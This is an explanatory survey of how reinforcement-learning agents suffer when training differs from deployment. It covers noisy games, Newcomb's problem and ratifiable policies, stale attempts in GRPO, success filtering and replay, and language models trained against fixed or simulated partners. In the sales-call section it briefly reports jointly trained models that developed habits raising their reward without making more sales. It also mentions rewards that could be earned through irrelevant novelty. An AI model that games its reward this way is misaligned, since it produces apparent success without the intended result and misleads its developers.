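Researchers built 60 variants of simplified *PacMan*, *Pong* and *Breakout*. They added noise by slightly altering the transition probabilities, so that normally impossible moves sometimes occurred. They then compared agents trained in the noisy game with agents trained in the normal game, testing both in the noisy game. In several variants, the agents trained without noise scored higher. The scores were averaged over 500 agents with 1,000 training episodes each, and the result appeared with both Q-learning and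 Sarsa.

The effect also appeared when training and testing differed in another character's behaviour. In *PacMan*, agents trained with randomly moving ghosts did better against ghosts that could teleport than agents trained with the teleporting ghosts. Changing how the opponent's paddle moved in *Pong* gave a similar but smaller advantage.

For example, suppose turning left is worth 1 on average and turning right is worth 0. Without noise, one try of each is enough to find the better action. If each result includes random noise with a standard deviation of 3, an agent that tries each action four times and compares the averages picks the wrong one 32% of the time. With 100 tries of each, it is wrong 1% of the time. Noise-free training helps here because the agent has little experience and the noise does not change which action is best.

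If the noise does change the best action, an agent trained without noise learns the wrong one. In the cliff walk, an agent trained without wind learns to walk along the edge, which is a bad policy if it will later face gusts.

Bono and colleagues found that the advantage depended on exploration. Agents trained without noise did as well as or better than agents trained with it when both had tried mostly the same actions in the same states. When the two had explored different parts of the game, training with noise worked better. They also report correlations of 0.43 in *PacMan* and 0.26 in *Pong* between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward. Given how they define the reward difference, these positive correlations would imply the opposite pattern, so the comparison between groups is the clearer evidence.

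With unlimited experience, tabular Q-learning could find the best policy for the noisy game by training in it, so the effect concerns what agents learn from limited training. Bono and colleagues used a constant step size of 0.05, so their agents' estimates also kept fluctuating with recent noise.

Noise can be even more damaging when the learner is a neural network. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) describes tests by Glossop and colleagues on a pole-balancing task, in which agents trained with noisy observations did worse at every level of test noise than agents trained without noise. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's own tests on three simulated robots, even mild observation noise during training badly impaired soft actor-critic on the two harder tasks. Averaged over the three tasks, periodic resets helped more as observation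 noise increased. In the most severe case, the agent's values diverged and it never recovered.

These results do not justify removing every difficulty from training. Fictitious Co-Play's agent, for example, needed practice with clumsy partners to cooperate well with people. Removing noise that only obscures which action is best is safer than removing behaviour that calls for a different action.

### A goalkeeper trained in a day

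In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) used several of these techniques to train a goalkeeper for the commercial video game *EA SPORTS FC 25*. Sample efficiency mattered because the game produces only about 120 steps of experience per second on a standard development machine. The game's makers have adopted the method for the latest release in the series.

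The program makes one update per step and resets the agent's networks every 100,000 steps. After each reset, it pauses play and trains intensively on the stored experience. Until the first reset of each training phase, half of every batch comes from recordings of the game's hand-written goalkeeper. The program then drops these recordings so that the agent can learn to outperform that goalkeeper. Because a full match gives a goalkeeper little to do, the agent practises in short scenarios designed with a professional goalkeeper.

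Training took 18 to 24 hours, whereas standard soft actor-critic needed four days just to match the existing goalkeeper. In a separate test of 2,000 shots, the new goalkeeper saved 73% and the existing one 66%. Against an experienced human player, the new goalkeeper saved 54% of shots and the existing one 48%. Removing the resets and intensive reuse hurt performance.

Testers then looked for situations that the agent handled badly. In three of them it succeeded 28%, 14% and 0% of the time, compared with 90% in its last training phase. For each scenario in turn, the researchers trained new networks for 200,000 steps, drawing half of every batch from the new scenario and half from earlier experience. The table shows success rates after each round.

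| Test | Before | After scenario 1 | After scenario 2 | After scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last training phase | 90% | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| Scenario 1 | 28% | 78% | 70% | 69% |
| Scenario 2 | 14% | 0% | 60% | 49% |
| Scenario 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The third scenario is so hard that 14% is close to the best the researchers expected. Each round made one scenario far more common in training than in a real match. This fixed most of the specific weakness, but success in scenarios from earlier rounds declined. Sestini and colleagues warn that the agent may specialise too much if a new scenario requires behaviour that conflicts with what it has learned.

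## Partners and environments that predict the agent's policy

Rival pricing programs learn from the prices an agent has charged. Other partners form expectations before the agent acts, for example by reading about it, meeting other copies of it or examining its code. They respond to the agent's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action, as well as to the action it takes.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving probably gives better results. The maker then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Once other drivers know these cars rarely take risks, they cut in front of them more often. Trips take longer,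 and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on randomly chosen days, but not the effect of always driving carefully.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example in decision theory is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it predicts two-boxing.

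Suppose the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of its random choices. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the predictor independently predicts one-boxing with probability $p$. One-boxing then pays $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ on average, and two-boxing pays 1,000 more.

| How often the policy one-boxes | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
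| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 51,000 | 50,950 |
| 95% | 950,000 | 951,000 | 950,050 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

A Q-learner that prefers two-boxing and explores at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ one-boxes 5% of the time, because half of its random choices are one-boxing. After enough trials, it values one-boxing at 50,000 and two-boxing at 51,000, so it keeps two-boxing. But an agent that always one-boxed would get 1,000,000. The learner's estimate is correct for occasional one-boxing by an agent that usually two-boxes, which is the only kind it has tried.

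Exploration also changes what the predictor does. The learner's reward averages 50,950 in training because its random moves lead the predictor to fill the box 5% of the time. When exploration ends, the predictor stops filling the box and the reward drops to 1,000.

### A predictor that foresees exploration

If the predictor instead foresees the action itself, even when the agent chooses at random, one-boxing always pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays 1,000, so the same learner soon prefers one-boxing. One-boxing is still better if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, because it pays 900,000 on average and two-boxing pays 101,000. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of the problem have this kind of predictor, and that a reinforcement learner can treat it as part of an ordinary fixed environment.

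The two predictors correspond to two ways of valuing an action, which Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, writes as

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \mathrm{do}(a)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[R \mid a].$$

Causal decision theory uses the left-hand value, the expected reward if someone set the action from outside without changing anything the action doesn't cause. It recommends two-boxing because the choice can't change what is already in the box. Evidential decision theory uses the right-hand value, the expected reward given that the agent takes the action. It recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough.

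Exploration that the predictor can't foresee works like a randomised experiment, so it measures the causal value of each action. If the predictor foresees the exploration, the rewards also reflect the link between action and prediction. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) showed that an agent ends up following evidential decision theory if it repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar past problems.

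Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an exploring agent can take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule calls for it, and a partner may be able to predict one case but not the other. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it, and both start by cooperating. The opponent doesn't foresee the agent's random defections, so they earn more reward than cooperating would, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually comes to expect defection, but the agent treats this change as unrelated to its own choices.

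### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is general. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available while that policy is in force:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(s,a) = \max_b q_\pi(s,b).$$

Here $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the environment responds to policy $\pi$ and the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards.

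They prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, provided that the learner estimates the value of each action and eventually chooses only the actions with the highest estimates. The theorem also assumes that the estimates become accurate if the policy converges. Q-learning and Sarsa meet this second condition if they never stop trying every action, use suitable step sizes, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy.

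To see why, suppose the policy settles but still sometimes takes an action $a$ when another action $b$ is better under that policy. As the estimates become accurate, the estimate for $b$ eventually stays above the one for $a$. The learner then stops taking $a$, which contradicts the assumption that its policy had settled.

In Newcomb's problem with the independent draw, two-boxing pays 1,000 more than one-boxing under every policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. The best policy is to always one-box, but the learner can't converge to it.

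The learner may still one-box most of the time. Suppose it starts with a strong preference for one-boxing, weights all past results for each action equally, and lowers its exploration rate towards zero but never stops exploring. When it occasionally tries two-boxing, it eventually gets about 1,001,000, so it switches to two-boxing. The predictor then expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The learner gets 1,000, its estimate for two-boxing drops, and it switches back. About one of these switches per 1,000 exploratory two-boxings is enough to keep its estimates for the two actions about equal. The policy never settles, but the learner one-boxes almost all the time. Pricing programs can similarly keep returning to high prices through spontaneous coupling.

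A learner that stops exploring can also settle on one-boxing. If exploration doesn't continue forever, Bell and colleagues' theorem requires only that the actions a policy actually takes are equally good, and any policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement.

Ratifiable policies can also be the best ones. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who knows the traveller's policy, picks a city with the same probabilities. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. But an epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades favours one city at any given time, so its policy never converges. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo carried a smaller penalty, learners that chose higher-valued actions more often, but not always, reliably found the best mix if their randomness faded slowly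 enough.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable. A causal decision theorist can say that the two-boxing learner is right, since taking both boxes adds 1,000 whatever the predictor has done. But a designer who chooses the policy before the predictor examines it influences the prediction, and so should deploy a one-boxer even if they accept causal decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) likewise notes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend that an agent modify itself to follow a slightly different theory.

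### Missing data and the wrong comparison

The learner values one-boxing at 50,000 because the opaque box was full in only 5% of its training rounds. The box would always be full for an agent that had settled on one-boxing. A designer who knows how the predictor works could correct for this with importance weights, giving rounds with a full box a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and the others a weight of 0. This would raise the estimate for one-boxing to the correct 1,000,000.

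With the same weights, though, the estimate for two-boxing becomes 1,001,000, so Q-learning still chooses two boxes. This part of the failure comes from the learning rule, which compares actions while holding the policy fixed. To find the best policy, the learner would have to compare the averages for whole policies in the last column of the table.

In other games, better data would be enough. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game in which the opponent draws its action from the agent's own policy. Both get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. An agent that prefers B and explores at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gets an average of 0.1 for choosing A and 0.95 for choosing B, so it stays with B. But always choosing A is ratifiable too. If the agent spent some time with A as its usual choice, A would average 1.9 and B only 0.05, and the agent would have no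 reason to return to B.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the learning rule so that agents predict their own actions along with the rest of the world and treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent can cooperate with an identical copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma because it expects the copy to make the same choice. If the agents' initial beliefs give some probability to the truth, their play approaches an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent has rarely tried.

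### Learning from whole policies

Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could predict the expected reward of a whole policy, though they say it is unclear how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that scores policies in a small Newcomb problem, with 1 dollar in the transparent box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the correct threshold for those amounts. But it had nothing to learn, because the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy.

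An agent without that information has to try out policies and see how the environment responds. Researchers study this problem as performative reinforcement learning. Many methods repeatedly retrain the agent in the environment its latest policy produced. The goal is a performatively stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment it produces. Mandal (2026) explains in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this test evaluates alternative policies without accounting for how they would change the environment. Always two-boxing passes the test and always one-boxing fails it, as with ratifiability.

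Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the policy that earns the most once the environment has responded to it. Their method makes small random changes to the current policy, measures how each altered version does after the environment responds, and moves in the direction that did better. Suppose an agent one-boxes 5% of the time. A version that one-boxes 4% of the time averages 40,960, and one that one-boxes 6% of the time averages 60,940. The method therefore increases one-boxing, although two-boxing still pays 1,000 more under each of these policies.

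Chen and Huang proved that their method gets as close as desired to the best policy if the environment changes smoothly with the policy and the agent visits every state often enough. The objective also includes a reward for keeping the policy random, which has to be large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. Halving the error takes roughly 16 times as many policy evaluations. If the partners are people, each evaluation also has to last long enough for them to notice the new policy.

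Many partners judge an agent's policy from its recent behaviour. Suppose the predictor predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice. A learner that two-boxes 95% of the time and considers only the immediate reward again values one-boxing at 50,000 and two-boxing at 51,000. One-boxing fills the box for the next round, but the learner usually two-boxes in that round, so it usually credits the full box to two-boxing.

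In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) solve this by repeating one action for a block of rounds longer than the partner's memory and learning from the block's average reward. In blocks of ten rounds, one-boxing averages at least 900,000 and two-boxing at most 101,000, so the learner comes to prefer one-boxing.

Policy regret compares the learner's total reward with what it would have earned by taking some other action from the start, taking into account how the partner would have reacted. Standard regret changes the learner's actions but keeps the partner's reactions to the original ones. With blocks of a suitable length and a fixed set of actions, policy regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average policy regret per round shrinks towards zero. No learner can guarantee this against a partner with unlimited memory,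 because such a partner could punish it forever for its first move.

### Predictable exploration

Another approach is to make the agent's exploration predictable. Abram Demski proposed this in a 2017 post, *Predictable Exploration*, for agents based on logical inductors. These algorithms assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what the agent's own program will do. If the agent explores using pseudorandom numbers that the predictor can also compute, the predictor can compute when the agent will one-box and fill the box. The agent then learns what one-boxing pays when the predictor expects it.

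Demski raises two objections. If the agent can predict its own exploration too, it already knows which action it will take, so its estimates for the other actions may be meaningless. And in a prisoner's dilemma, a partner that can see the agent is about to cooperate may defect, which teaches the agent to defect as well. He adds in the comments that exploring predictable actions doesn't teach an agent when it should act randomly, as it should in Death in Damascus.

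He suggests dealing with exploitation by exploring over policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates slightly more often than it expects its partner to. In the prisoner's dilemma from the pricing section, each player gets 3.6 from mutual cooperation and 2.0 from mutual defection. If NicerBot cooperates 5 percentage points more often than it expects its partner to, a partner that always defects gets 2.09 on average, while one that always cooperates gets 3.6. A partner that recognises NicerBot therefore has a reason to cooperate. The agent learns that NicerBot does well and starts to use it outside exploration too.

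Demski also points out problems with this idea. Some agents based on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot anyway. A shrewd partner might also defect on purpose to get an even more generous policy, because the agent learns from the partner's reactions which policies earn more reward.

Demski proposes a two-stage decision process for agents that foresee their own exploration. The agent chooses a policy after a short computation, then thinks for longer and uses the result to apply that policy. A partner that computes for longer can predict the choice of policy, including any exploration, but the agent can't predict it when choosing. An agent that chooses too early, however, may know too little to choose well. Demski's follow-up post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), left open how early the choice should come. A 2018 post, *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*,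 tried to make predictable exploration mathematically precise, but its author later added a note saying it had major flaws.

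## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Many of the mismatches described so far also affect language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at solving maths problems, writing code or dealing with customers. The model's actions are the words it writes, and it may be writing to a person, a simulated user or another model.

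### The training loop

A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each task, and a program scores each attempt, for example by checking the final answer. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, then gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the others 0, each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure −0.6. The update makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

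GRPO is an on-policy method, so it works best with attempts from the current model. As the model trains, its probability of giving a particular answer to a maths problem changes, although whether that answer is correct does not. In the stag hunt, the problem with old attempts was instead that the partner's behaviour had changed.

### Attempts from a slightly different model

An agent's attempts at a task can be slow to generate. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of software tasks that can take more than 100 minutes. Many systems therefore train asynchronously, with some machines generating attempts using an older copy of the model's weights while others update the model.

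The program that generates the attempts (the sampler) and the program that computes the updates (the trainer) can give the same token different probabilities, even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers. The gap is usually small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences of up to 1.0 for a few tokens. A difference that large means that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

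Importance weights can correct for both problems. If the trainer gives a token probability $p$ and the sampler gave it $q$, the weight is $p/q$. Multiplied over a whole attempt of 1,000 tokens, even a ratio of 1.01 for each gives a weight of about 21,000. Programs therefore often weight each token separately and truncate the weight at a maximum $C$:

$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{p}{q},\, C\right)$$

GRPO also limits its own updates by clipping. With a typical setting, it stops raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt once the token is 20% more likely than when it was sampled, and stops lowering the probability of a token from a failed attempt once the token is 20% less likely.

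Weighting each token separately corrects for how likely the current model is to choose that token, but not for how often the preceding text occurs. Suppose an older model guessed a customer's travel date at the start of half its conversations, and the current model does so in a tenth. Even with the weights, half of the later tokens in the data still come from conversations that began with a guess, rather than a tenth.

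Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared several corrections on a small model learning number puzzles. One sampler used the model's current weights at reduced precision, and another kept the initial weights throughout the 40 training steps. The corrections included truncated importance weights and score centering, which subtracts the average update direction under the sampler's probabilities. That average would be zero if the sampler and trainer assigned the same probabilities.

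| Correction | Accuracy, low-precision sampler | Accuracy, outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model solved 8.2% of the puzzles before training and 46.5% after training on its own fresh attempts. Centering was enough for the low-precision sampler because the numerical disagreement between the sampler and the trainer stayed about the same size. Outdated weights are harder to correct for because each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased.

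Li and colleagues therefore also refresh the sampler when the importance weights become too uneven. On the small model, this did no better than combining truncated weights with centering, but on a model about three times as large, it prevented collapses that other corrections did not.

### How much staleness is tolerable

In that experiment, going 40 updates without a refresh lowered accuracy by at least 14 percentage points. However, Zheng and colleagues trained only on attempts at least 256 updates old and matched the accuracy of training on fresh attempts. They tested six models on maths and coding problems.

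With ordinary GRPO, training on older attempts slowed learning and lowered accuracy. Without clipping, accuracy at first rose much higher, sometimes as high as with fresh attempts, but training later collapsed. The older attempts therefore still contained useful information that clipping had discarded. Clipping mostly affected tokens where the model had been unsure what to write next, which are often the most informative.

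Among the tokens that clipping could affect, the M2PO method drops those with the largest values of $(\log p/q)^2$ until the average over the remaining ones is at most 0.04. The average would reach that limit if the probability of each remaining token had changed by about 20%. M2PO excluded 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for clipping.

The number of updates is an incomplete measure of staleness because some updates change the model more than others. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of updates between refreshes, $S$, and the learning rate, $\eta$, which sets the size of each update. Training with plain GRPO stayed stable when the product $S\eta$ was below a roughly constant limit. If the sampler is refreshed a quarter as often, the highest stable learning rate is therefore about a quarter as large. This may help explain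 why 40 updates did more damage in one experiment than 256 in another, though the models and methods also differed.

Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ sometimes only delays collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, so halving the rate roughly doubled it. A run that is still improving may therefore be unstable. *Beyond Precision* (2026) likewise found that truncating the weights or leaving out extreme tokens sometimes only prolonged the stable period.

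The effect of reusing attempts also depends on the training method. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), a model trained for 4,096 updates did about equally well whether it generated new attempts every 512 or every 2,048 updates, but did worse when it used only one initial set of attempts. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell with every algorithm tested when the number of updates per set of attempts rose from 4 to 16.

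These corrections deal with changes in the model itself. If its conversation partner is also learning, weights based only on the model's own words do not correct for replies the partner would no longer give.

### Attempts that arrive too late

Asynchronous training can also change the mix of tasks. Short attempts finish first, so a trainer that uses attempts in order of arrival initially gets too many short ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model could then learn a false connection between an answer's length and its reward. Solar's training system therefore accounts for length and staleness when assembling a batch.

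Discarding the stalest attempts can have a similar effect. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that this may remove more of the harder problems, because longer attempts become staler while the model is still working on them. For example, suppose the trainer makes an update every five minutes and discards attempts more than eight updates old. Attempts that take ten minutes can still be used, but those that take an hour are always discarded. The model then gets no training on hour-long tasks, and importance weights cannot correct for the missing attempts.

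### Dropping tasks with identical results

If all eight attempts at a task succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. DAPO, an open-source training system that Yu and colleagues released in 2025, drops such tasks and samples others until the batch is full. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that the task stays in is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

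| True success rate | Chance of staying in | Success rate in the attempts that stay in |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 87% |
| 90% | 57% | 82% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 10% | 57% | 18% |
| 1% | 8% | 13% |

In the filtered data, easy tasks look harder than they are and hard tasks look easier. With GRPO, this does not change the average direction of learning, because the dropped attempts would have contributed nothing. Replacing them only makes the average update larger. The exception is when the update includes a term besides the advantages, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model, because the dropped attempts would have affected that term.

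The filter does cause bias if another part of the program learns success rates from the filtered data. For example, a network trained to estimate the model's chance of success would predict 87% for a task that the model solves 99% of the time.

The exact rule also matters if the model can decline a task. Suppose half of customer requests are impossible because a record is missing, and the model succeeds at the others half the time. It can't tell the two kinds apart. A success earns 1, a failure 0, and passing the request to a human colleague 0.4. Attempting every request earns 0.25 on average, which is less than 0.4, so the model should pass them all on.

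A filter that drops every task without a success removes all the impossible requests. In the remaining data, attempts succeed at least half the time, so the model learns to attempt everything. A filter that drops a task only if all its rewards are equal avoids this mistake. If the model sometimes attempts an impossible request and sometimes passes it on, the rewards are 0 and 0.4, so the filter keeps the task and the model learns to pass it on.

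### Replaying past successes

Other programs store successful attempts and reuse them. *RLEP* (2025) starts with a model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the program stores the correct ones. In a new training run, each update combines fresh attempts with a few stored successes. The new model matched the earlier one's best score within a few updates and then surpassed it. When every fresh attempt at a question fails, the model can still learn from a stored success.

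*ExGRPO* (2025) also chooses which successes to replay. According to *DyJR* (2026), *ExGRPO* groups questions by how often the model has recently solved them, and for each question it replays the stored success with the least uncertainty in word choice. Half of each batch comes from the store, and replay begins only once the model solves at least 35% of questions on the first attempt.

Storing only successes does little harm in maths, where a correct answer stays correct, but it can mislead a model whose success depends on a partner. Suppose that guessing a customer's travel date works 30% of the time and asking works 60% of the time, but the store always supplies a successful guess because the model was more certain when it wrote the guess. If half of the guesses in the training data come from the store, guessing appears to work 65% of the time, which makes it look better than asking. Importance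 weights that correct for changes in the model would not remove this bias, because they do not account for the missing failures.

### Bonuses for surprising answers

Language models can also receive exploration bonuses. *CDE* (2025) gives a model extra reward for answers it finds surprising. The surprise $B$ is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. With $r$ as the reward for the task itself, the combined reward is

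$$\tilde r = r + \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right),$$

where $\alpha$ scales the bonus and $\kappa$ limits it to a fraction of the task reward. If a wrong answer earns 0, its bonus is also 0, however surprising it is.

Even with the limit, training can favour a less accurate method. Let $\kappa = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$. A routine method whose tokens each had a probability of 90% earns a reward of 1.11 when it is correct. An unusual method with token probabilities of 40% reaches the limit and earns 1.5. If the routine method is correct 90% of the time and the unusual one 70%, their average rewards are 0.99 and 1.05, so training favours the unusual one. At $\kappa = 4$ the unusual method averages 0.88, and training favours the routine one. The preference for unusual methods also weakens during training, because a method becomes less surprising as the model uses it more.

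With this kind of bonus, people use the same model that explores, so its final policy can retain some preference for unusual answers. Training a separate policy for exploration, as in DeRL, would avoid this but require a second model.

*Count Counts* (2025) gives the model a bonus for novel text, estimating novelty from how often the model has produced similar text. It excludes some irrelevant novelty, such as computer code in maths tasks where the model can't run code, which could otherwise earn a bonus without helping the model solve the problem. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several related methods, including one that uses random network distillation.

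### Training against a fixed partner

In negotiation, much of what the model learns depends on its partner. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, study what happens when a model trains against one fixed partner and then meets others. They call the resulting loss the static-counterpart mismatch:

$$\Delta = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{deploy}}$$

$J_{\text{train}}$ is the model's average reward with its training partner, and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is the same model's average reward with the partners it meets in deployment. Suppose a deal earns 1 if the partner gives in and 0.4 if not. If the training partner gives in 50% of the time and deployment partners give in 10% of the time, $J_{\text{train}}$ is 0.70 and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is 0.46, so the mismatch is 0.24.

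Wang and colleagues prove that the mismatch is positive exactly when high rewards tend to come from conversations that are less likely with the new partners. Hülskamp and colleagues derived the same kind of covariance for prediction errors.

The experiments used models with 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in a game where two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first number in the table is how often the players agreed. The second is the average value the model obtained, as a fraction of the value of all the items to it, with failed negotiations counted as 0.

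| Trained with | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7%, 0.68 | 79.4%, 0.29 | 59.6%, 0.19 |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4%, 0.53 | 88.4%, 0.52 | (training partner) |
| A learning partner, model A | 97.4%, 0.55 | 94.8%, 0.56 | 98.4%, 0.57 |
| A learning partner, model B | 97.4%, 0.79 | 92.9%, 0.63 | 92.7%, 0.57 |

The model trained with Qwen lost more than half of its reward with either new partner. The one trained with DeepSeek lost almost nothing with GLM-5.2. A fixed training partner therefore does not always cause a large mismatch, and the choice of partner can matter more than whether the partner also learns. Model B trained with a learning partner but still did worse with new partners.

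A lower reward can also mean that the new partner is a tougher negotiator. This only partly explains the lower reward of the model trained with Qwen, because that model obtained 0.29 from GLM-5.2, while the other three models obtained at least 0.52.

Agreement rates alone can also mislead. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model reached agreement with its fixed Qwen partner 86.5% of the time but with DeepSeek only 52.3%. Its average value was about the same with both, 0.23 and 0.24, because it settled for less in its deals with Qwen.

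Wang and colleagues propose a method that trains the agent and its partner at the same time, each on its own reward, and sometimes pairs each with an older version of the other. They also applied it to sales calls, where a model tries to get a customer's permission for further contact. With customers simulated by GPT-5.5, the model trained this way succeeded in at least one of three calls for 89.6% of customer profiles, compared with 84.6% for the best model trained with a fixed partner.

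Training with three fixed partners gave a success rate of only 64.2%, although a varied set of partners had helped in *Overcooked*. The researchers suggest that what the model learned from some partners interfered with what it learned from others. When both sides learned jointly and received the same reward, they developed habits that raised the reward without making more sales, and success fell to 38.0%. The tests used only simulated partners, so they did not measure how the models would do with people.

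### Simulated users and real ones

Developers often train assistants with simulated users because human conversations are slow and expensive to collect. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants that differed only in their simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, and the other was the same model further trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

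The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants at once and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, a rate indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the imitation of real users won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the other trained assistant.

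Both kinds of training had appeared to work, based on automated scores. The scores below are out of 100 and come from the same language models that supplied the training rewards.

| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With the imitation of real users | With an imitation not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
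| Trained with the imitation | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-playing user raised the score by 20 points with that user, by about 12 with unfamiliar simulated users, and by no detectable amount with people. The people did only writing tasks, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a gain with an unfamiliar simulator is weak evidence of a gain with people.

A larger model imitating real users produced a significantly better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

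*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users who brought the same airline and shop requests to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated users tended to give all the relevant information at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages.

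The participants were also playing assigned roles, so they may have behaved differently from real customers. The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators trained to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following rather than to more realistic behaviour.

An assistant that trains with cooperative users may learn to act as if users will always explain what they want. Suh and colleagues found some evidence consistent with this when they compared their best assistant with one whose training conversations began with a real person's message and continued with a role-playing model. When the assistants talked with the more realistic simulated user, both their scores fell as conversations went on, but the scores of the one trained with the role-playing model fell much faster. The study didn't measure what the assistants expected of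 users, so this is "belief" only in the earlier sense of a pattern of choices.

Developers can also train a user simulator to be less cooperative. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained one on human conversations and on 13 kinds of behaviour seen in real users, such as withholding preferences and changing requirements partway through. Agents trained with this simulator scored higher than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user with all nine unfamiliar simulated users, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1.

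These additional behaviours improve coverage, but the simulator may produce them more or less often than real users do. An agent trained with too many secretive users could learn to keep questioning people who have already said what they want.
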